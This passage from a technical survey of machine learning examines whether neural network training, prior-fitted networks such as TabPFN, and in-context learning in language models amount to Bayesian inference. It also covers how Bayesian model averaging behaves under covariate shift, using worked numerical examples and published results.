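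Kobialka and colleagues' example makes this easy to calculate. The smallest value of ½(u² + v²) for a given product uv is |uv|, so a squared penalty on the weights acts like a lasso penalty on β. Take 100 units and a prior variance of 0.1 for every weight. The prior for β is then close to a bell curve with variance 100 × 0.1² = 1. If someone observes an output of 3 at x = 1, with noise of variance 1, the posterior mean of β is about 1.5. The MAP estimate of the weights minimises

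½(3 − β)² + 10|β|

which gives β = 0. The posterior density is highest where every weight is zero, but there is very little volume near that point. Weight decay is thus a Bayesian method only in the weakest sense, and how strong it should be can't be read off from what the prior implies about functions.

Dropout switches off random units at each training step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when making predictions, running the network several times and using the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. They argued that training with dropout approximately fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Ian Osband objected that this spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate, whereas a posterior's should.

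A small example supports his argument. Suppose 100 units each contribute one weight to an estimate of a single quantity, and dropout switches off each unit with probability one half and doubles the remaining weights to compensate. If the measurements average 2, the weights that minimise squared error give predictions with a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20. These figures are the same after ten measurements or a million, whereas the posterior standard deviation, with noise of variance 1 and a wide prior, would fall from 0.32 to 0.001. Users can lower the dropout rate as data accumulate, but the uncertainty then depends on how they tune the rate.

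The Bayesian interpretation of training has the best support for deep ensembles. In 2020, Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov called them approximately Bayesian, because networks trained from different random starts end in different low-loss regions, and averaging over them covers more of the posterior than describing one region in detail would. Izmailov's later Monte Carlo study partly supports this, since it found that the ensembles' predictions were closer to the true posterior's than were those of a common approximation built around a single region. Mingard and colleagues also see their results as justifying ensembles, because if SGD sampled from the posterior, an ensemble would be a set of posterior samples.

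But an ensemble weights each function by how often training reaches it, and these frequencies need not equal posterior probabilities. Even in the infinite-width limit, an ordinary ensemble's spread generally differs from the posterior's. In the experiment with noisy digits, most training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the million or so draws from the approximate posterior. Noisy labels are common in practice, and users particularly need a good measure of uncertainty when they have them.

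## Networks trained to predict from examples in their input

Researchers can choose a prior first and train a network to do the Bayesian calculation, rather than look for a prior in a finished learner. They write a program that generates small datasets at random, then train the network to take a whole dataset as input and predict a missing label. The weights then stay fixed, and the network makes predictions for a user's new dataset without further training.

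### A network that forecasts coin tosses

Suppose a program picks a coin's probability of heads, p, uniformly between zero and one, and tosses the coin three times. The network receives the first two results, but not p, and outputs a probability that the third is heads. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The program repeats this with millions of coins.

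Consider the sequences that begin with two heads. A coin lands heads twice in a row with probability p² and three times with probability p³. Averaged over all the coins, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4, so three quarters of the sequences that begin with two heads continue with a third. If the network forecasts heads with probability q after two heads, its average loss there is

−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q)

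which is lowest at q = 0.75. Measured in bits, the loss is 0.81 at q = 0.75 and 0.94 at q = 0.9. For h heads in n tosses, the same reasoning gives the best forecast as

∫ pʰ⁺¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp / ∫ pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule, the posterior predictive probability under the flat prior. A network that minimises its loss on these coins therefore makes Bayesian predictions, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

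Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove this for any distribution of tasks. Let D be the examples in the input, x the new case, P the distribution that generates the data and q the network's forecast. The average loss is

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[entropy of P(y | x, D)] + E[KL(P(y | x, D) ‖ q(y | x, D))]

The entropy term is the same for every network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the forecast is from P and is zero only when the two are equal. So the best possible forecast is P(y | x, D), the posterior predictive with the task distribution as the prior. This is a predictive match, and the prior is known because someone specified the task distribution.

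SGD still finds the network's weights, but this argument doesn't depend on whether SGD samples them from a posterior. The hypotheses in this Bayesian calculation are coins, and the weights only determine how well the network does the calculation.

Real networks only approximate the ideal forecast, because they have limited capacity and training ends before the loss reaches its minimum. The errors can improve predictions on new tasks. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, a type of network described below, on linear regression tasks from a finite set. When the set was small, the predictions resembled Bayesian inference under a prior confined to those tasks, which was the prior that had generated the training data. When the set was large enough, they instead resembled ridge regression, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior over all linear regression tasks, and they were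 more accurate on tasks outside the set.

### Prior-fitted networks

Müller and colleagues call their method a prior-fitted network. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which can use information from the other items in the input when it processes each one. They leave out the usual markers of position, so the order of the examples cannot affect the forecast. This guarantees one of the two conditions for exchangeability. The other, which concerns the order of future observations, depends on how well training has worked.

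The first tests used Gaussian processes with fixed kernels, where the exact answer is known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more datasets. Another test also put a prior on the kernel's settings, so no exact formula existed. The network's forecasts had a lower loss than those of two standard approximations, and the network was more than 200 times as fast as either. On small Bayesian neural networks, it matched the score of a standard Monte Carlo sampler in about one ten-thousandth of the time.

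The method only needs a program that generates data, so nobody has to write down a likelihood. This partly answers the commenter on Steinhardt's essay who said that nobody could write down a likelihood for his four-variable causal graph. But someone would still have to choose which distributions to generate the data from, and the network would only approximate the posterior.

To generate training data for tables, Müller and colleagues wrote a program that picks a random network architecture and random weights, then runs random inputs through the network. They tested the trained transformer on about 20 real tables, simplified to two classes, with 30 labelled rows at a time. The transformer did better than XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on 12 tables, tied on two and did worse on seven. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities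 and the observed frequencies, was 0.025, against 0.066 for XGBoost and 0.089 for a Bayesian neural network fitted by a common approximation. Müller and colleagues had adjusted the program's prior using six other real tables, so it was not based purely on what they believed beforehand.

*Universal priors* (2026) also compares a transformer's estimates with an exact answer. The transformer learns from data generated by many priors, which a program draws from a specified distribution, whereas empirical Bayes usually fits one prior to the data. With only two, five or ten possible priors, the exact Bayesian estimate is easy to compute. The transformer's estimates differed from it by much less than the exact estimate's own excess error, which comes from not knowing which prior is right.

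### TabPFN

TabPFN is a family of prior-fitted networks for ordinary tables, and its prior is a program that creates causal models. The program builds a graph in which some variables influence others and picks the strength and form of each influence at random. It then generates rows of data with random noise and chooses some variables as inputs and one as the label to predict.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), published in *Nature*, presented the second version of TabPFN, which handles tables of up to 10,000 rows. It says that methods based on boosted decision trees had dominated tabular data for 20 years. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the second version was the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from the company Prior Labs, raised the limit to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. It reports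 that this version outperformed tuned trees on the TabArena benchmark and matched AutoGluon, a complex ensemble of models that takes four hours to tune. These are the developers' own results. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) continues the line, and its references include offshoots for time series and for estimating causal effects.

These results suggest that a prior over invented causal models covers many real tables fairly well. Prior Labs found that further training on real data improved the predictions, so the coverage is not perfect. That training also changes what the network corresponds to, because real tables do not come from the program that defines the prior.

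### When real data differ from the generated data

Suppose someone trains the coin network only on coins with p between 0.4 and 0.6, all equally likely, and a user then gives it 20 tosses of a two-headed coin. Two things can go wrong. First, the exact posterior predictive probability of another head is only 0.57, and it can never exceed 0.6 however many heads follow, because the prior excludes coins with p above 0.6. Second, the network's forecast may be far from 0.57, because only about one in 190,000 training sequences would begin with 20 heads, so a mistake there would hardly have affected the training loss.

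The same can happen with tables. Data that drift over time are a common example, because the original TabPFN prior generates every row of a table from a single unchanging model. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the prior by giving each generated table a second random causal model, which takes time as input and alters the strength of a few influences in the first. The changes can affect the inputs, the frequency of each label, or the relation between them.

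They trained the new version on about 30 million generated tables and tested it on eight artificial and ten real datasets that drift. Each method learned from earlier periods and predicted later ones. The table below compares the new version with the best other method on each measure. For two classes, AUC is the probability that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

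| Later periods | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, drift prior | 0.754 | 0.844 | 0.126 |
| Artificial data, best other method | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.164 |
| Real data, drift prior | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.062 |
| Real data, best other method | 0.712 | 0.820 | 0.083 |

The gains are much smaller on real data, where the difference in AUC is well within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues think the gains are smaller partly because the artificial datasets drift more and partly because real drift is more complicated. On real tables from the same periods as the training data, the new version was slightly less accurate than the unmodified TabPFN (0.814 against 0.822).

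The unmodified TabPFN is a useful comparison because it differs from the new version mainly in its prior. On an artificial dataset whose groups of points move over time, the unmodified network tended to keep the boundary from the earlier periods, while the new version moved the boundary and became less confident further into the future. Across the artificial datasets, the unmodified network had a calibration error of 0.322 on later periods, or 0.164 when given each row's time as an extra input.

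An incomplete prior can still be useful. On the real datasets, the unmodified network had a calibration error of 0.083 with the time included, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 for three methods based on boosted trees. The designers of a prior that allows for drift also don't necessarily believe it. Helli and colleagues call their prior a heuristic that doesn't reflect the true dynamics of many real datasets, and they used 12 other datasets to tune the method.

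### Learning from a prompt

Language models also learn by minimising log loss, in their case on the next word or piece of a word. Once trained, they can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains several film reviews labelled positive or negative and then an unlabelled one, a model can usually supply the missing label.

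The argument about coins applies only partly here. The ideal predictor of the training text would be the posterior predictive for whatever process produced that text, but nobody wrote that process down, and most text doesn't consist of labelled examples drawn from a common source.

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues studied a simplified setting in which a hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and choosing words according to the current state. Each text also has a hidden "concept". They proved that, under further assumptions, a language model that has perfectly learned the distribution of these texts must infer a prompt's concept by Bayesian inference.

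### The test by Falck, Wang and Holmes

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea on real language models. They began with the example of a clinical trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's forecast for a patient should not change, on average, after it has generated results for others. This is the martingale condition, which every exchangeable forecaster satisfies.

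They used three kinds of data for which the right Bayesian answer is easy to compute:

- tosses of a coin with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a disease

The prompts described the data as independent draws from one distribution. Each language model then extended the observed data one item at a time, producing up to 200 separate continuations for each setting. The models were two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

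The first check compared the average of the first half of the generated data with that of the second half. The second checked whether an item was related to the next item in the same way as to later ones:

E[(Zᵢ₊ₖ − Zᵢ₊₁) Zᵢ] = 0

Both checks are needed because the gambler who thinks that luck evens out would pass the first and fail the second. About half of the tosses he generated would be heads throughout the sequence, but after a head he gives the next toss a 0.3 probability of heads and the one after that 0.58. Falck and colleagues allowed for chance by comparing the language models' results with the range that a Bayesian with a flat prior would produce 95% of the time.

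With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most of the language models stayed within the Bayesian range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated tosses, the models fell outside it more often. On the bell-curve data with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's numbers varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who accepted the prompt's description would produce a variance above 1, because the noise alone contributes 1. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian range.

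A third check was whether the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as a Bayesian's should, roughly halving when the number of observed tosses quadruples. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models whose developers had further trained them to follow instructions, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them less Bayesian. They also trained the smaller GPT-3 further on 10,000 sequences from coins with uniformly random biases, much as the coin network described above was trained. GPT-3 then came closer to passing but still failed some of the checks.

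### What a failure rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They take this hypothesis to mean that a language model treats the data as independent draws from a fixed but unknown source, which by de Finetti's theorem is the same as treating the data as exchangeable. A clear failure of the martingale condition rules out every prior over fixed coins, however strange.

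Violating the martingale condition doesn't rule out Bayesian inference over other hypotheses, since every forecaster matches some prior over whole sequences. A Bayesian predicting coin tosses can violate the condition if they think the coin might change or a person invented the tosses. People who invent tosses tend to alternate too often, and a model trained on human writing could reasonably predict that pattern. The hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' proof don't treat examples as exchangeable either, although Falck and colleagues say the proof's other assumptions make the result similar to a model that does.

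Longer runs are also a harder test, as Falck and colleagues recognise. If a language model has a 1% chance of going astray at each toss but otherwise behaves like a Bayesian, it will go astray at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. They therefore concentrated on short runs and discarded outlying ones.

The failure matters to the company with the clinical trial even if some unusual prior explains it. The company knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant, so it needs forecasts that don't depend on it. A language model that is Bayesian over the wrong hypotheses could still give different forecasts depending on which patient it filled in first.

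### Building in exchangeability

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, start by assuming that a sequence model is exchangeable and ask what it can then do. Their example is assessing a patient's mental health through a series of questions. Writing down a prior over mental states would be hard because nobody observes them directly. But a model that predicts the answers and treats them as exchangeable already implies such a prior, and a user can estimate the uncertainty about a patient's mental state by having the model generate the remaining answers many times. They call this observation tautological and credit it to de Finetti.

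Exchangeability here applies to whole answers or documents, since the order of words within them matters. A standard transformer does not treat documents as exchangeable, because it marks the position of every word. Ye and Namkoong tried three remedies on simple examples: training on shuffled copies of the data, adding a penalty for sensitivity to order, and changing which earlier items each item can use. The third worked best, and in one comparison it gave much better estimates of uncertainty with 41 times fewer weights.

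They also describe the initial training of a sequence model as empirical Bayes, because this training is a search for the forecasts that give past data the highest probability. The resulting prior comes from other patients' answers, but it is fixed before a new patient answers any questions, so it is an ordinary prior for that patient.

### Work since 2025

The Bayesian reading still has supporters. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defends it on theoretical grounds, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a Bayesian account meant for large models in practical use. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes an intermediate position.

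*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) extends the martingale test to transformers that choose actions using a record of earlier actions and rewards. If such a transformer samples its actions from a posterior, adding future experience simulated from its own posterior predictive should leave its probability for each action unchanged on average. The usual design can't be tested this way because it doesn't generate such experience, so the researchers built two variants that do.

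Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, argue that coin tosses and random numbers are unlike the tasks people usually give language models. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers included in the input. The martingale condition requires a model's probabilities to stay the same on average. Because the question has only a few possible answers, Kim and colleagues could read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

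On a question from a common-sense test, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, as did extra training that rewarded agreement between the model's early and later forecasts. The settled averages are consistent with the martingale condition but don't prove that it holds, since individual sequences could still violate it.

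The settled forecasts were not always better. Llama's results on the common-sense questions were:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 78% | 0.197 |
| The same, with extra training | 77% | 0.067 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has a coherent "true" belief that it does not reach immediately. This is hard to accept given the second row, where the repeated answers settled on forecasts much less accurate than a direct answer. The third method improved calibration on a different set of questions, from 0.246 to 0.128, but worsened it here. Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfying the martingale condition makes forecasts consistent with one another but does not ensure that they are calibrated.

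## Bayesian and ordinary networks when the inputs change

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but there is a more direct argument that Bayesian inference should be reliable under covariate shift. Suppose each hypothesis h describes only how the output depends on the input, and not how common each input is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

The probabilities of the inputs are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel. The posterior for a checkout camera depends on which pictures were in its training set, but not on how likely anyone was to take them. A later run of dark pictures without labels gives no reason to revise it. (Sollich's model of the SVM doesn't meet this condition. It makes inputs scarcer near the boundary, so even unlabelled inputs are evidence about where the boundary lies.)

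In the gardener's example, if the two grades differ only in a cold autumn, spring sowings leave the posterior at 0.8 for ordinary seeds and 0.2 for premium. If 30% of ordinary seeds and 90% of premium seeds germinate in a cold autumn, the forecast for a seed sown then is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If 80% of the supplier's packets are ordinary, 42% of these seeds will germinate, so the forecast is calibrated even though nobody has sown in autumn before. But if half the packets are premium, 60% will germinate, and spring sowings could not have revealed the mistake.

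Many priors also make the posterior less certain away from the data. One such prior is a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, a length scale of 0.1 and a variance of 1. After one noise-free training example, the posterior variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.05 from the example, 0.63 at 0.1 and almost 1 at 0.3.

The argument has three further premises. The prior must give some probability to a hypothesis that is true for both the old and new inputs. The computed posterior must be exact or nearly exact. And the prior must be right about whatever the training data don't determine, because more data of the same kind can't correct errors there.

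One experiment in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the Monte Carlo study described earlier, met these conditions almost perfectly. The true function was a network whose weights the researchers drew from the prior, which isn't possible with real data. They used that network to generate 120 noisy points in three separate intervals, then sampled from the posterior of a network with the same design. The predictions were confident near the points and uncertain elsewhere, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the average prediction.

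### Posterior samples on corrupted images

Wilson, in *When Bayesian Orthodoxy Can Go Wrong*, says he and his colleagues were surprised to find that accurate inference often made predictions worse under covariate shift, where people often expect Bayesian methods to behave more sensibly. The finding came from the same Monte Carlo study, which tested networks on corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blurring and added noise, at five intensities. The Bayesian average over 720 sampled networks had beaten a deep ensemble on ordinary pictures, but it did worst of the five methods compared on the corrupted ones. At high intensities, even a single SGD-trained network beat it.

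To find out why, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, used networks small enough to sample from many times. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits and convolutional networks on the digits and on CIFAR-10. For each, they compared a Bayesian average over 90 posterior samples, a MAP network trained by SGD with weight decay, and an ensemble of ten MAP networks. The test sets included corrupted pictures and pictures from other sources, such as house numbers for the digit-trained networks.

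They also report the most striking case from the earlier study's larger network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. But on heavily pixelated pictures, which people can still recognise, the Bayesian average got 44% right, while the MAP network got 69%.

The table gives the accuracy of the fully connected network on digits. The last column is for mean-field variational inference, which needs less computation and approximates the posterior by giving each weight an independent normal distribution.

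| Test digits | MAP network | Bayesian average | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

On house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP network. But on photographs from a different collection, it did better than the MAP network, though not better than the ensemble.

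A model that makes more errors can still be useful if the probabilities it assigns to its predictions fall accordingly. On the corrupted photographs, the Bayesian average's probabilities were better overall than the MAP network's. But under heavy corruption they were much worse than the ensemble's, and on the most heavily pixelated pictures they were also worse than the MAP network's.

### Dead pixels

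The simplest explanation involves dead pixels, which are zero in every training example. The handwritten digit images have many of them near the edges. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies a dead pixel by a weight w and adds the result to its other inputs. During training the product is always zero, so w has no effect on the likelihood. If w is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. In MAP training, only the penalty affects w, and the penalty is lowest at w = 0.

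Now suppose noise gives the pixel a value of 3 in a test picture. Take a unit whose other inputs add up to 0.5, and let the prior for w be a standard normal distribution. In the MAP network the unit still outputs 0.5. In a network sampled from the posterior it outputs

max(0, 0.5 + 3w)

This output is zero in 43% of the sampled networks and averages 2.6 in the rest. The overall average is 1.46, almost three times the MAP network's value. The next layer was never trained on such outputs. The prior in the digit experiment was narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the effects of many dead pixels add up. If 100 of them carry noise with a standard deviation of 3, their combined contribution to the unit has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100, which is again 3.

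The disturbance remains after averaging over the posterior because the unit is nonlinear. A linear unit would output 0.5 + 3w, which averages 0.5, so the noise would only widen the uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues show the same result for Bayesian linear regression, where the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. They conclude that the problem is specific to models that are nonlinear in their weights.

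The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, but the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution and affects the output once noise makes the pixels unequal. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues found the directions in which the training digits vary most and least. Along the directions of least variation, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation worsened the Bayesian average's predictions but barely affected the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation worsened both about equally.

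For a convolutional network, it matters whether some combination of pixels within small patches never varies. Shifting a digit sideways preserves such regularities but adding noise breaks them, which fits the finding that noise did far more damage.

The problem can arise without any shift. With only 50 training digits, many combinations of pixels happened not to vary in training but varied in the test set. The Bayesian average got 53.4% of the test digits right, compared with 66.4% for the MAP network. With 1,000 training digits, both got about 90% right.

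### Which unused inputs matter

In these experiments the prior was wrong about inputs that never varied in the training data. Under this prior, the corner of a picture was likely to matter for recognising a digit, which nobody believes. The MAP network did better because it gave these inputs a weight of zero, which was both the most probable value under the prior and the right one. The Bayesian calculation was accurate, and the prior included good hypotheses, since the MAP network is one of them.

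A weight of zero isn't always the right choice for an input that was always zero in training. Suppose a network that monitors a factory boiler has an input for an alarm that never sounded during training. MAP training sets the alarm's weight to zero, so if the network gives an 88% probability that all is well, it still gives 88% when the alarm sounds. If the alarm instead adds 3w to the network's final output before it is converted to a probability, with w a standard normal variable, the Bayesian average drops to about 72%. Most engineers would prefer the second answer. The training data can't distinguish the alarm from the dead pixel, so deciding which to ignore requires knowing what they measure.

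The repair that Izmailov and colleagues propose is to put this kind of knowledge into the prior. For the weights of the first layer, they use a bell curve with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, the weights have a variance of only ε, so they stay near zero in every sampled network. The prior requires the training inputs but not their labels, and no examples of the shifted data. It does, however, assume that whatever never varied in training is irrelevant. That suits noisy pictures, but it would make the boiler network ignore the alarm.

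The new prior brought the Bayesian average roughly level with ensembles in several tests, but different shifts needed different priors. On digits, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but helped little with changes in brightness or added fog, which shift the average pixel value. If every pixel increases by c, the output of a convolutional filter changes by c times the sum of the filter's weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore designed another prior that keeps this sum small. It helped a lot with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise.

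Neither prior accounts for inputs that are informative in training but useless later. In another experiment, ten extra pixels identified the correct digit in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. The convolutional MAP network got 48.6% of the test pictures right, the ordinary Bayesian average 64.3%, the average with the covariance prior 64.4% and the ensemble 73.0%. Bayesian averaging clearly beat the MAP network, but the covariance prior made almost no difference.

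Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty increases for inputs far from the training data. To prepare for unseen shifts, they draw many small samples from the training set, which differ by chance, and treat them as different environments. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift. Their prior is not fixed in advance, and they use the new inputs as evidence about the hypotheses, which the original argument for Bayesian inference assumed they were not. The method's success suggests that the usual fixed priors are poor where there are no data.

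### Approximate methods under shift

Before anyone had sampled accurately from these posteriors, the experimental evidence seemed to favour Bayesian methods. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. They included approximately Bayesian methods, such as dropout and variational inference, and methods not intended to be Bayesian, such as ensembles and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data, much like Platt scaling. The table shows calibration errors across 80 combinations of corruption and intensity, for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the combinations exceeded.

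| Calibration error | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

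Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of calibration under shift. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no similar gain, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. Variational inference over more of the network did best on shifted digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had trouble getting it to work on larger problems.

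The results with posterior samples suggest that more accurate Bayesian inference would not do better still, and the dead pixels explain why. An ensemble averages networks that are each close to a MAP estimate, so all its members give dead pixels weights near zero. Dropout also starts from such a network. Even without weight decay, SGD usually leaves these weights near their small starting values.

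Mean-field inference makes predictions steadier under noise because it underestimates the uncertainty in the weights. Suppose the two pixels that are always equal have weights w₁ and w₂, each with a standard normal prior, and the data determine w₁ + w₂ to within about 0.01. The exact posterior leaves w₁ − w₂ with a standard deviation of 1.41. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it can keep the sum precise only if both distributions are narrow, which gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.014. It therefore understates the uncertainty about the difference, which the data never tested, by a factor of a hundred. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* warns that when Bayesian methods improve results on corrupted data, this may be a sign of poor approximation to the posterior.

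A recent comparison used shifts that occurred naturally, unlike the artificial corruption of photographs. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network to identify sleep stages from electrical recordings of mice. They tested the networks on similar mice and on five other groups, including mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The table shows some of the nine approximate methods they tried. The score, macro F1, is averaged over the three sleep stages and reflects both missed and false detections. A perfect score is 100.

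| Macro F1 | First network, similar mice | First network, other groups | Second network, similar mice | Second network, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Bell curve, last layer only | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Langevin sampling | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| Ten bell curves | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

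Averaging helped more on the unfamiliar groups than on the familiar one, especially with the first network. The size of this gain is uncertain because separate training runs of the first MAP network varied widely. The methods in the last two rows, which combine separately trained networks, performed best overall. For the first network, the ensemble also halved the error rate on the cases that remained after the most uncertain ones were sent to a person, averaged over all possible shares of cases sent. But none of the methods reliably predicted where two human experts would disagree.

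These results don't contradict those of Izmailov and colleagues, because Sørensen and colleagues did not test an accurate sampler. The results support averaging over several differently trained networks, but they don't show that the corresponding prior was good.

### Confidence far from the data

The worst overconfidence occurs far from all training examples. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this is almost unavoidable in ordinary ReLU networks. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the network's outputs change at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest output and the others almost always grows without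 limit, so the highest class probability approaches one.

Suppose that in its last region a two-class network outputs f = 0.5x, which it converts to a probability by 1/(1 + exp(−f)). At x = 4 the probability is 0.88. At x = 20 it is 0.99995, even if no training example was nearby. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that images offer some protection, because pixel values have limits and an input can't move away forever. But the probabilities may still be very high within those limits. Hein and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't involve priors. During training they search for inputs away from the data where the network is most confident, and penalise that confidence.

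In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp Hennig offered a Bayesian remedy that leaves most of the trained network unchanged and puts a bell curve around the weights of the last layer. In the example, if the slope has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the averaged probability is 0.84 at x = 4 and 0.97 at x = 20. It never exceeds 0.977, the posterior probability that the slope is positive, because the uncertainty about f grows in proportion to f. Kristiadi and his colleagues proved that such a limit below one exists under fairly general conditions.

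This solves the problem only in part. A forecaster who knew nothing about distant inputs would give each class a probability of one half, as the Gaussian process above would, rather than 0.977. The limit also gets closer to one as the posterior for the last layer narrows. In the sleep study, the bell curve over the last layer gave the same scores as the MAP network, and its probabilities were no better. The posterior was probably very narrow, since the training set had about 3.7 million four-second windows, and the limit describes inputs infinitely far away, which recordings from another laboratory are not. Ovadia and colleagues had also found that methods confined to the last layer improved little on an ordinary network.

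### When no hypothesis is true

The dead pixels cause trouble because the posterior stays wide, but a posterior can also do damage by becoming narrow if the prior contains no true hypothesis. Suppose an output is exactly x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is a straight line. With plenty of data, the posterior concentrates on y = x − 1/6, the best-fitting line on average. This line is off by at most 1/6 between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 it predicts 2.83 when the true value is 9. After 10,000 examples, the posterior standard deviation of the line at x = 3 is about 0.009, so the Bayesian is almost certain of an answer that is wrong by more than 6.

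Under misspecification, unlike when a true hypothesis is available, the best hypothesis depends on where the inputs fall. Inputs spread evenly between 2 and 4, for example, would have led to a line with a slope of 6. Covariate shift can therefore make a good posterior bad even though the relation of output to input is unchanged.

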